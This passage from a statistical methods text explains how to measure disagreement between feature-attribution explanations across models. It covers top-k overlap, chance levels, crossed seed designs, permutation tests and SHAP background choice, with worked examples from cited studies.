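overlap = |T_k(a) ∩ T_k(b)| / k

*Jaccard distance* divides by the number of features in either set and subtracts the result from 1:

J = 1 − |T_k(a) ∩ T_k(b)| / |T_k(a) ∪ T_k(b)|

For a given k, each overlap corresponds to exactly one Jaccard distance, so both measures rank pairs of explanations in the same order. With k = 3, sharing three, two, one or no features gives Jaccard distances of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Reporting both adds no information, and overlap is easier to explain.

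Neither measure depends on the order within the top k. *Rank-biased overlap* takes the order into account by averaging the overlap at every depth, with more weight on the top of the list. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the form

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(l−1) O_l + p^d

where O_l is the overlap of the top l features and the sum runs from l = 1 to d. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls. At p = 0.5, half of the weight is on the single top feature. Hwang and colleagues set p = 1 − 1/d, which spreads the weight over the whole list.

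*Sign agreement* is stricter than top-k overlap. It counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations:

sign agreement = (features in both top-k sets with the same sign) / k

One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against denial. Top-k overlap would record them as agreeing about bankruptcy.

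Rankings can also use or ignore the sign of each attribution. Krishna and colleagues rank features by absolute size, so the top features are those that mattered most in either direction. Apicella and colleagues rank by signed value, so the top features are those that most favoured the predicted class. A feature with an attribution of −0.6 comes first by absolute size and probably last by signed value, so overlaps from studies that rank differently are not comparable.

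For the three models, the measures give:

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cosine distance | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 1 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top-3 sign agreement | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.75) | 0.95 | 0.75 |

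By Euclidean distance, C is seven times as far from A as B is. By top-3 Jaccard distance, C is identical to A and B is not. By top-1 Jaccard distance, B is identical to A and C is not, while by top-2 Jaccard distance all three models are identical.

### Ties and near-ties

A and B have different top-three sets because credit history and age are only 0.01 apart. Even a tiny difference in attributions can change which features are in the set. When Hwang and colleagues explained the same trained model repeatedly, they found small Euclidean distances but frequent changes in the top three, which they connect with closely spaced attributions. An analyst can check for this by recording the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th features in every explanation. If the gap is smaller than the noise floor, the explanation doesn't determine which of the two belongs in the set.

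Exact ties need a rule as well. A decision tree that uses two of ten features gives the other eight an attribution of zero, so its top three must include a feature it never uses. Which one depends on the software, which often goes by the order of the columns. If ties are broken the same way for two trees, the trees may share a top feature that neither uses. Hwang and colleagues leave exact ties to their sorting routine for the top-3 sets, but take the first tied column when finding the single leading feature. Leaving features with zero attribution out of the top k would avoid the problem.

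The next table shows how each measure responds to three changes in one of the two attributions, assuming the analyst ranks features by absolute size.

| Measure | Doubling every value | Reversing one feature's sign | Swapping two nearly equal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Large change | Change grows with the feature's size | Almost no change |
| Cosine distance | No change | Change grows with the feature's size | Almost no change |
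| Spearman, Kendall | No change | No change | Same change anywhere in the list |
| Top-k overlap, Jaccard | No change | No change | Change only at the edge of the top k |
| Sign agreement | No change | Change if the feature is in both top-k sets | Change only at the edge of the top k |
| Rank-biased overlap | No change | No change | Larger change near the top |

### What two random explanations would score

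An overlap of 30% means little without knowing how much two unrelated explanations would share. Suppose two rankings of d features are random and independent. Each feature in the top k of one ranking has a probability of k/d of being in the top k of the other, so the average overlap is k/d. The average depends only on the fraction of features in the set. The number of features affects the spread, because the standard deviation of the overlap is

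(1 − k/d) / √(d − 1)

Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement is one reason the contrast between sources of randomness is weaker on their image datasets. The top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 inputs, which they think makes two attributions more likely to agree incidentally than on tabular data, where the top 10% is only a handful of features. The table gives the level of agreement expected by chance for four of their datasets, with k rounded to a whole number.

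| Dataset | Features | Top 10% | Average overlap by chance | Standard deviation | Chance of sharing at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 21 | 2 | 9.5% | 20 points | 19% |
| Optical Digits | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 11 points | 46% |
| ISOLET | 617 | 62 | 10% | 3.6 points | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 307 | 10% | 1.6 points | Over 99% |

The claim is correct if "incidental agreement" means sharing at least one feature. But Apicella and colleagues report the share of the top k features that overlap, which is about 10% by chance on all four datasets. A high overlap by chance is more likely on the small datasets. Two random rankings of Waveform's features will overlap by half or more 19% of the time, while for CIFAR-10 even a 20% overlap would be six standard deviations above the average. ISOLET's top 10% is also not a small set, at 62 features. The size of the image set therefore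 doesn't explain the contrast.

Real image attributions, however, are not random rankings. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar attributions, and if two networks both give their highest attributions to the centre of every picture, their overlap will exceed 10% whatever the picture shows. The analyst can estimate this effect by comparing one network's attribution for an image with another network's attribution for an unrelated image. Any overlap above k/d in that comparison comes from patterns that appear in the networks' attributions for all images.

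Since the chance level is k/d, overlap tends to rise with k for reasons unrelated to the models. Apicella and colleagues found higher overlap at larger k, and moving from the top 5% to the top 25% raises the chance level by 20 points on its own. A simple correction is

(overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

which is 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for identical sets. An overlap of 40% becomes 0.37 if k is 5% of the features and 0.20 if k is 25%.

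The other measures have chance levels too:

- Spearman's and Kendall's correlations average 0 for random rankings. The standard deviation of Spearman's is 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.58 for four features. Two random rankings of four features reach 0.8 or more one time in six, so the 0.8 in the loan example is weak evidence of agreement.
- Sign agreement averages k/(2d) if signs are also random and equally likely to be positive or negative.
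- Cosine similarity averages about 0 if signs are random. If the analyst first takes absolute values, it is far higher. For many independent, normally distributed attributions it is about 0.64.
- Rank-biased overlap with p = 1 − 1/d averages 1 − p^d, which is 0.68 for four features and about 0.63 for many. A value of 0.65 may look like moderate agreement, but it is what unrelated rankings would produce.
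- Euclidean distance has no chance level until someone specifies how large random attributions would be, and Hwang and colleagues build randomised reference models for this purpose.

The loan example has too few features for top-3 overlap to mean much. Any two sets of three features out of four must share at least two, so the Jaccard distance of 0.5 between A and B is the largest possible. It exceeds the average of 0.375 for two random rankings, even though no attribution differs by more than 0.01 between A and B.

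### Comparing many explanations with their mean

With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs of explanations for each input. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, propose a cheaper summary for text classifiers, whose explanations give each word a relevance score. They compute the *mean correlation with the mean explanation* as follows:

1. Set aside some of the models' explanations of a text and average the rest, word by word.
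2. Compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between each set-aside explanation and that average.
3. Repeat until every explanation has had its turn, then average the correlations.

Bogaert and colleagues set aside a tenth of the explanations at a time. This matters because an explanation automatically correlates with an average that includes it. Even if the explanations were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.1 for 100 models and 0.45 for five, instead of 0.

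Converting each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) makes the values roughly normal. A confidence interval can then be computed by taking the mean z plus or minus two standard errors and converting both ends back to r. If 100 models have a mean z of 0.87, which corresponds to r = 0.7, and the standard deviation of z is 0.3, the interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.73. This interval covers uncertainty from training randomness for one text, not variation between texts.

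The same group had earlier used a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance across words of the models' average explanation, and the noise is the variance across models for each word, averaged over words. They changed measures because this ratio can be the same whether or not the models rate the words in a similar pattern. Suppose two models score a four-word text (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 5, 3, 5), and two other models score it (3, 3, 1, 5) and (1, 5, 3, 3). Both pairs have the average (2, 4, 2, 4) and the same variance on every word, so their signal-to-noise ratios are equal. But the correlation between the two models' scores is 1 in the first pair and 0 in the second.

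The example also shows a weakness of correlation. The scores (1, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 5, 3, 5) differ by 2 on every word but are perfectly correlated, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlation to compare settings and then plotting the spread of scores for each word.

A correlation with the mean is higher than a typical correlation between two models, because averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual models. Suppose the analyst leaves out one explanation at a time, every pair of explanations has the same correlation r, and all m explanations have equal variance, which can be set to 1. The average of the other m − 1 explanations then has variance (1 + (m − 2)r)/(m − 1), and its covariance with the explanation left out is r. The correlation with the mean is therefore

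c = r √(m − 1) / √( 1 + (m − 2) r )

For large m this is close to √r, so squaring the reported value gives roughly the pairwise correlation. With 100 models, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, report values of around 0.7 for one class of texts. An auditor who wants to know how closely a retrained model's explanations will match the current model's should expect a correlation of about 0.5. The 0.7 figure is relevant only to someone who plans to publish the average explanation.

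The average can also hide groups of models, as Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 50 models all give one explanation, the other 50 all give another, and the two explanations are uncorrelated. Each model's correlation with the mean of the others is again 0.70, and the average pairwise correlation is again about 0.5. Neither average distinguishes this split from a set in which every pair correlates at 0.5. A histogram of the pairwise correlations does, because the split produces one peak at 0 and another at 1. Computing all 4,950 correlations for a sample of inputs is usually feasible once the explanations exist.

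### An early comparison of measures

Müller and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how much the choice of measure matters across equally accurate models. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 recurrent networks on AG News, a news dataset. Only the initial weights varied. They kept every network whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

| Dataset | Features | Networks kept | k | Average overlap by chance |
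|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | About 43 words per text | 20 of 20 | 11 | About 26% |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 99 of 100 | 4 | 25% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 100 of 100 | 8 | 27% |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 51 of 100 | 8 | 24% |

The kept networks had similar accuracy and gave nearly the same class probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between two networks' outputs was at most 0.03. Differences in confidence therefore can't account for much of the difference in their explanations.

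They computed explanations with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For each pair of networks, they averaged four measures over the inputs that both networks classified the same way. *Feature disagreement* is one minus the top-k overlap, and *sign disagreement* is one minus the sign agreement. The other two measures were the Euclidean distance between the explanations and the Euclidean distance between their absolute values.

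The top-k and Euclidean measures usually gave clearly separate ranges of values, and which kind showed more difference depended on the dataset and the explainer. Müller and colleagues conclude that people should not rely on only one kind of measure without knowing which suits the application. Sign disagreement was much higher than feature disagreement on AG News and Dry Bean, but the two were nearly equal on Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, where networks that shared a top feature almost always gave it the same sign.

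The separation between the two kinds of measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures have different units, so a feature disagreement of 0.5 can't be compared directly with a Euclidean distance of 0.1. For KernelSHAP and LIME, Müller and colleagues divided the Euclidean distances by the largest one observed, so a single unusual pair of networks could make all the others look similar. Ranking the pairs of networks by each measure and comparing the rankings would have avoided the problem.

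They did make such a comparison for pairs of explainers, ranking the ten possible pairs from most to least similar for every network. By Euclidean distance, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair for every network on all three tabular datasets. By feature disagreement, they were typically the least similar pair on Dry Bean and Breast Cancer. A likely reason for this reversal is that both explainers produce small numbers compared with KernelSHAP and LIME, so the Euclidean distance between them is small even when they rank the features quite differently. The measures' units can't explain it, because only the order of the pairs counts. The interviewed data scientists rejected this kind of comparison between explainers' values, which they said are not comparable.

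### Choosing before seeing the results

Eight measures and four explainers give 32 results, and an analyst who looks at all of them can find support for almost any conclusion. The analyst should therefore write down the choices below before computing any difference between models.

1. Start from the use of the explanation. For a letter that lists four reasons for a refusal, use top-4 overlap and sign agreement. If the question is whether salary matters more than credit score, count how often the models put those two features in the same order. If the amounts matter, use Euclidean distance, and use cosine distance if only the proportions do.
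2. Set k to the number of features that people will read. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' interviews typically looked at the top five to ten. If that is more than about a third of all the features, the chance level is so high that a measure of amount or order will be more informative.
3. Specify the details that change the numbers: whether to rank by absolute or signed value, how to break ties, the value of p for rank-biased overlap, and whether the attributions explain a probability or some other score.
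4. Add one measure that responds to changes the main one misses, and decide in advance how to interpret a conflict. If top-k overlap is low but Euclidean distance is small, near-ties are the first thing to check. If overlap is high but the distance is large, the models rely on the same features to different degrees.
5. Average over pairs of models for each input, and only then over inputs. With 100 models, an input on which all of them agree contributes 4,950 pairs, and one on which they split evenly between two classes contributes 2,450. Pooling all the pairs would give the easy input twice the weight. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* averages within each original observation for a similar reason, since some observations yielded more usable altered copies than others.
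6. Report the chance level beside every result, along with the spread across inputs. An average overlap of 80% could mean that every input loses one top feature in five, or that a fifth of the inputs have completely different explanations.

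## Separating the explainer's own noise from differences between models

A difference between two models' attributions can include noise from the explainer. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom one trained network rates as a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. They explained this prediction five times with KernelSHAP, changing only the explainer seed. Two of the five runs had no top-three feature in common, and no feature reached the top three in more than three runs. An analyst who explained two networks once each and got those two lists would probably conclude that the networks used different features.

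Explaining one model twice gives the noise floor. With several models and several explainer seeds, an analyst can also calculate how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

### Explaining every model under every seed

In a *crossed design*, the analyst explains every model under every explainer seed, so five models and five seeds give 25 attributions for each input. The attribution of model m under seed s then has four parts:

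φ(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s)

Each part is a list with one number per feature:

- μ is the average attribution over all models and seeds.
- α(m) is the *model effect*, the amount by which model m differs from the average whatever the seed.
- β(s) is the *seed effect*, the amount by which seed s shifts the attributions of every model. If a seed happens to draw background examples with unusually low debts, for instance, debt will look more important in all the models.
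- γ(m, s) is the *interaction*, a shift that occurs only for model m under seed s. One network may react strongly to a few odd background examples that barely affect the others.

Let A, B and C be the variances of α, β and γ, each summed over the features. If the analyst draws two values independently from a distribution with variance v, the square of their difference averages 2v. Any part that two attributions share cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other, which gives three expected squared distances:

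| Comparison | Parts that cancel | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seeds | μ and α | 2(B + C) |
| Different models, same seed | μ and β | 2(A + C) |
| Different models, different seeds | μ | 2(A + B + C) |

The derivation assumes that the models and seeds are independent random draws and that the three effects are uncorrelated. The noise floor, in squared distance, is 2(B + C). Subtracting it from the squared distance between explanations with different models and different seeds leaves 2A, the part that comes from the models.

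Suppose the three averages are 0.030, 0.036 and 0.050. Then

A = (0.050 − 0.030) / 2 = 0.010

B = (0.050 − 0.036) / 2 = 0.007

C = 0.025 − 0.010 − 0.007 = 0.008

Differences between models account for 2A = 0.020, or 40%, of the raw disagreement. The seed effect accounts for 28% and the interaction for 32%, so 60% of the disagreement comes from the explainer. Noise can also cause most of the disagreement in neighbouring fields. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) labelled maths problems as hard or easy for a language model, and re-evaluating one saved model reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training seeds.

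The subtraction works only with squared distances. Subtracting the square roots of 0.050 and 0.030, which are 0.224 and 0.173, would attribute only 23% of the disagreement to the models.

The same calculation works for top-k overlap. Replace each attribution with a list that has a 1 for every feature in the top k and a 0 for every other feature. The squared distance between two such lists is 2k(1 − overlap), so the missing overlap splits into parts just as squared distance does. If two runs on one model share 85% of their top three on average, and runs that differ in both model and seed share 75%, then 15 of the 25 missing points are explainer noise and 10 come from the models. Replacing attributions with ranks does the same for Spearman's correlation. (For LIME, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the noise floor in this form, as the average Spearman correlation between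 repeated runs.)

The share of variance attributed to each source can depend heavily on the measure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) divides up the variance of automated scores for descriptions of a language model's internal features. For one model, paraphrasing accounted for 57% of the variance in one score and 5% in another. An analyst who plans to report top-3 overlap should therefore use top-3 overlap to calculate the share of variance due to differences between models.

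### How many models and how many seeds

A small crossed design gives a poor estimate of A. If all the variance in the example belonged to a single feature and the effects were normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate would be:

| Models | Explainer seeds | Attributions per input | Standard error, as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 82% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 51% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 38% |
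| 50 | 2 | 100 | 29% |

When several features vary separately, the errors are smaller, but the ordering stays the same. For a fixed number of attributions, using many models and only two or three seeds is better, and an analyst with a Rashomon set already has the models. Adding inputs helps less than it seems to, because every input goes through the same few models.

An estimate of A can also come out negative when the true value is small. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* with two kinds of curve showing how a model's predictions change with one feature. A partial dependence curve averages the prediction over the data at each value of the feature. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve adds up small changes in prediction across narrow intervals of the feature. They trained 30 models, each on fresh data, then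 held the models fixed and recomputed each curve on 30 new datasets. They took the variance between recomputations as the noise and subtracted it from the total variance to get the model part.

For one feature of an overfitted boosted-tree model, with curves computed from 250 validation examples, noise made up about 13% of the variance for partial dependence and about 67% for ALE. The share was probably higher for ALE because its curves used about 100 intervals, which left two or three examples in each. In some of the ALE results, the estimated noise exceeded the total variance, so the estimate of the model part was negative, and Heiß and colleagues left it out. That is reasonable for a single table entry, but an analyst who averages A over many inputs should keep the negative estimates, because dropping them would make the average too high.

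### Why fixing the explainer seed is not enough

An approach that takes less computation is to explain every model once with the same explainer seed and attribute all the differences to the models. This removes the seed effect but not the interaction between seed and model, because the same background examples affect each model's explanation differently. In the example, this approach gives 0.036 instead of 0.020, overstating the model part by 80%.

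Fixing the seed can also make a real difference look like noise. Suppose A is 0.004, with B and C as before. Two models explained under the same seed then differ by 2(A + C) = 0.024, which is less than the noise floor of 0.030. An analyst comparing the two figures would conclude that the difference is all noise. That would be wrong, because the noise floor includes the seed effect and the same-seed distance does not. Two models explained under different seeds would differ by 0.038, and subtracting 0.030 from that gives the correct model part of 0.008.

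Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, studied a similar problem in the accuracy of text classifiers. Training involves several random choices, such as which examples to use and in what order. Researchers measuring the effect of one choice often held the others at a single setting, and reached inconsistent conclusions about whether the order of examples in a prompt matters. Pecher and colleagues instead varied one choice ten times under each of 20 to 100 settings of the others, and averaged the resulting standard deviations.

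Their method keeps the answer from depending on one arbitrary setting. But the spread between models at a fixed seed, averaged over seeds, still reflects A + C however many seeds the analyst uses. To isolate A, the analyst has to subtract the noise floor or average each model's attributions over seeds before measuring the spread.

A fixed seed may also leave some randomness uncontrolled. KernelSHAP can randomly draw both the background examples and the combinations of features it evaluates. When it samples the combinations, the seed that Hwang and colleagues set does not control that draw. Any uncontrolled draw varies between runs and adds to C. If explaining the same model twice with every seed unchanged gives different attributions, some randomness is uncontrolled.

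Two models can also get different backgrounds from the same seed. One method that Hwang and colleagues tested sorts the training examples by the model's own predicted probabilities and samples from each fifth of the sorted list, and two models sort the examples differently. Saving the background examples once and using them for every model avoids this.

### Lowering the noise by averaging

Averaging an attribution over R explainer seeds divides the noise variance by R. If every model uses the same R seeds, the seed effect cancels and the expected squared distance between two models is 2(A + C/R). If each model has its own seeds, it is 2(A + (B + C)/R). With the example's numbers:

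| Seeds averaged per model | Same seeds for every model | Separate seeds for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Both columns approach 0.020, the true model part of the distance. The analyst needs eight shared seeds or 14 separate ones to bring the noise below 10% of the measured distance. Researchers who trace predictions to training examples instead of features also commonly average independent runs, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026).

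For KernelSHAP, using a larger background has the same effect as averaging repeated runs. When KernelSHAP evaluates every combination of features, the attribution is an average over the background examples, so averaging five runs with 100 examples each gives the same result as one run with all 500. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 to 1,600 examples for one type of network on a large credit dataset, the share of repeated runs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19%.

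Whether to average repeated runs of the explainer depends on what the analyst wants to know. Averaging helps to show how the models differ. But if a lender sends each applicant an explanation from a single run, that explanation includes the explainer's noise, so an auditor should measure disagreement using the lender's own settings.

### Testing for a model effect by shuffling labels

An estimate of A above zero could still be luck, especially with few models. A shuffling test shows how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed:

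1. Average each model's attributions over the explainer seeds.
2. Add up the squared distances between these model averages and the overall average.
3. Within each seed, shuffle at random which attribution belongs to which model, and repeat steps 1 and 2.
4. Do this 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles with a sum at least as large as the real one, divided by 1,000.

If it makes no difference which model produced which attribution, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so their sum will rarely be among the largest.

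Suppose two models are compared on one feature, debt, under six seeds, and the first model gives debt more weight than the second under every seed. Within each seed, the two model labels can be kept or swapped, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. Only keeping every label or swapping every label gives a gap as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five seeds, it could not fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, however different the models were. Three models and five seeds allow 7,776 arrangements and p-values below 0.001.

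The shuffling has to stay within each seed because attributions under the same seed share its effect. In a crossed design, free shuffling would mix the seed effect into the shuffled sums and hide a real difference between models. In other designs, it can create a false finding. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives an example with 21 language models from several families, where one metric correlated at 0.84 with how well the models transfer between languages. The p-value was 0.0001 with free shuffling and 0.405 with shuffling inside each family, so the correlation came mainly from differences between families.

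Biologists use a general version of this test called PERMANOVA, which starts from a table of distances between all pairs of observations. *MULTI-MODAL AND MULTI-REGION DISTANCE MODEL FOR NEUROIMAGING* explains that the distances need not be Euclidean, so an analyst could use Jaccard distances between top-k sets. However, PERMANOVA also reacts to differences in spread. If two models have the same average attribution but one is much noisier, the test may still report a difference. *Quantifying the spatiotemporal mechanical dynamics of engineered cardiac microbundles*, a study of laboratory-grown heart tissue, therefore pairs it with a separate test of spread, PERMDISP. This sensitivity matters for attributions because some models need many more samples than others for a stable explanation, as Müller and colleagues found. A crossed design helps by giving every model the same number of attributions,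 since *A hyaena on stilts*, a study of fossil limb bones, associates the problem with groups of unequal size.

Testing thousands of inputs one at a time would produce many false positives. A single test can cover all of them by adding the sums from step 2 across inputs and applying the same shuffle to every input. The shuffle has to be the same because the inputs in a run usually share one background sample, so their errors are related.

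Two separately trained networks are almost never identical, so with enough seeds the test will nearly always detect a difference. A small p-value therefore does not mean that the difference is large. The size of A shows whether the difference matters.

### What Hwang and colleagues measured

Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of disagreement on four tabular datasets with five types of model: single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. In the first half of their *dual-seed protocol*, they trained each type of model with five training seeds and explained all five resulting models under one explainer setting. In the second half, they explained one trained model under five explainer seeds. Each half gives ten pairs of attributions for every input.

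On the two smaller datasets, Diabetes (392 people) and German Credit (988), changing the training seed generally produced more disagreement than changing the explainer seed, though not for every type of model. On the two larger ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 people each), changing the explainer seed produced more. Hwang and colleagues consider this consistent with models varying more when trained on less data, but they do not claim that dataset size is the cause.

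The protocol is not a full crossed design. In terms of squared distance, its halves measure 2(A + C) and 2(B + C), and comparing them shows only whether A is larger than B. In the worked example the halves would be 0.036 and 0.030, so the training seed would appear to matter more, although the explainer causes 60% of the disagreement. The result for small datasets therefore does not show that most of the disagreement there comes from the models. The result for large datasets supports a stronger conclusion. If B is larger than A, then B + C is too, and more than half of the disagreement is explainer noise. (They compared whole distributions of distances under several measures, so this translation into variances is approximate.)

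Hwang and colleagues also pool the two halves to describe overall variability, but no pair in the pool differs in both model and explainer seed. In the example, the pooled average would be 0.033 instead of 0.050. They may already have the runs needed to include such pairs. Model 2 under seed 1 and model 1 under seed 2 differ in both, so distances *between* the halves would estimate 2(A + B + C). The estimate would be rough, because one half uses a single explainer setting and the other uses a single model.

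A full crossing of five models and five seeds is more practical on a subset of the test cases. One run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, so the 25 runs in a full crossing would take about 25 days. On 360 of those cases, all 25 runs together would take about as long as one run on the full set.

The size of A also depends on what the analyst allows to vary. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, points out that Hwang and colleagues fix the hyperparameters (training settings the analyst chooses) after tuning them. Bensmail trained logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. The most and least regularised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. One gene, HMGCS2, was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data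 splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones. Varying only the training seed would not have revealed this difference, because a regularised logistic regression has only one set of best weights for given data.

### How often the top features changed

The table shows how often one FT-Transformer's top features changed between KernelSHAP runs that used 100 randomly chosen background examples. Each percentage is a share of all pairs of runs on the same input.

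| Dataset | People | Features | Top three features differ | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Diabetes and German Credit, most changes are near the cutoff for the top three, and the leading feature usually stays the same. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons, so swaps between the third and fourth features cannot explain the instability. For 67.7% of the people in that dataset, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature. That figure can only rise as the analyst adds runs, just as ambiguity rises with the number of models, so the pairwise figure is better for comparing studies.

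Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions had the less stable explanations for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest this is because some confident predictions have small, nearly tied attributions.

On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, KernelSHAP evaluated 1,024 combinations of features and kept only ten features in each explanation. Two runs on the same network chose different top-three sets in 78% to 84% of comparisons. Even if the explanations of two such networks shared none of their top three features, that would be weak evidence that the networks differ.

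### Randomised references and the noise floor

Hwang and colleagues judge whether a distance is large by comparing it with distances between randomly generated explanations. They use one random model for amounts and another for rankings.

For amounts, they use the *Dirichlet distribution*, which divides a fixed total into random shares. The total is 0.4, about the average total attribution in their data. A leading group of r features, about a third of them, receives a fraction ρ of the total on average, and a number κ controls how closely each random division follows that average. The expected squared distance between two independent divisions is

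2T² / (κ + 1) × ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) )

where T is the total and d the number of features. They let ρ run from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15, and use the square root of the smallest result as their threshold. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the threshold is about 0.125.

For rankings, Hwang and colleagues use the *Mallows model*, which randomly shuffles a central ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^t, where t is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order from the central ranking. At q = 0 every ranking is identical to the central one, and as q approaches 1 the rankings become completely random. They set q to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and use the smallest of the three average distances as the threshold. This threshold is 0.298 for the top-3 Jaccard distance on German Credit.

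With these thresholds, the share of comparisons that exceed the Euclidean threshold rounds to 0% on every dataset, while 24% to 49% of the FT-Transformer's comparisons exceed the top-3 threshold. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability. A small distance can indeed hide a change in the top features, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast because the references are not equally strict. The Dirichlet reference compares two independent divisions of the total, while the Mallows reference compares two light shuffles of the same ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations with random backgrounds were typically 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation that used all the training data, so a distance of 0.125 between two of them would have been extremely unusual.

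The top-3 threshold of 0.298 has no practical effect, because the smallest possible top-3 Jaccard distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the set exceeds the threshold. The figures of 24% to 49% are therefore how often the sets differed. The formula for the mildest reference, the Mallows model at q = 0.3, implies that two rankings have different top threes about 57% of the time, so the repeated runs were more stable than that reference. The threshold is misleading here because it is an average over many pairs, but the comparison applies it to one pair at a time.

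Their report on individual applicants avoids this problem. They average the Kendall distance (the number of feature pairs in opposite orders) over all ten pairs of runs and compare this with the same average for sets of five random rankings. For the applicant at the start of this section, only 0.2% of the random sets disagreed at least as much, so that explanation is unusually unstable. For the median German Credit applicant, 68% of the random sets did.

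A randomised reference also cannot replace the noise floor for deciding whether two models differ. The noise floor is measured by running the explainer repeatedly on one model, while the reference depends on an assumption about what random explanations look like. If repeated runs on one model differ by 0.01 and two models differ by 0.05, the models almost certainly differ, even though 0.05 is far below the reference of 0.125. Conversely, the disagreement among the applicant's five explanations exceeded a randomised reference, although all five came from one model. The reference instead helps judge whether a disagreement is large enough to matter to someone reading the explanation.

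### The background data are part of the question

Some differences that look like explainer noise come from changing the background data. A SHAP attribution explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction over that data, so the choice of background determines whom a person is compared with. Suppose a linear model multiplies debt by 1, and an applicant has a debt of 30. If the background contains all applicants and their average debt is 20, debt receives an attribution of 10. If it contains only approved applicants and their average debt is 10, debt receives an attribution of 20, which is also correct.

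Explanations that use different random background samples from the same population estimate the same quantity, so the differences between them are noise. Changing the population changes the quantity being estimated, and averaging explanations from two populations would estimate neither quantity. When comparing models, the analyst should therefore draw every background from the same population. If each retrained model takes its background from its own latest training data, some of the measured disagreement will reflect changes in the applicants.

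The same issue affects a popular way to stabilise SHAP. Instead of sampling 100 training examples, the analyst groups the training data into 100 clusters with K-Means and uses one representative of each. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the results were often further than those from random sampling from the explanation that used all the training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the average Euclidean distance from that explanation was 0.026 to 0.051 with K-Means and 0.006 to 0.010 with random sampling. For decision trees, the top three features differed from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random sampling.

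K-Means can shift the result because the prediction for an average person can differ from the average prediction. For example, a model might give a risk of 1 to anyone with a debt above 50 and 0 to everyone else. If a cluster contains nine people with a debt of 10 and one with a debt of 100, their average risk is 0.1. But their average debt is 19, so the model gives their representative a risk of 0. K-Means repeats this error in every run, so rerunning the explainer cannot reveal it. The representatives may also have combinations of values that no real person has.

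This gap does not make a K-Means explanation wrong, because the explanation compares the person with a simplified population. Hwang and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in target, not as an error against the true Shapley values. An analyst comparing models can use a K-Means background if its representatives are an acceptable comparison group. Otherwise, a larger random sample is safer.

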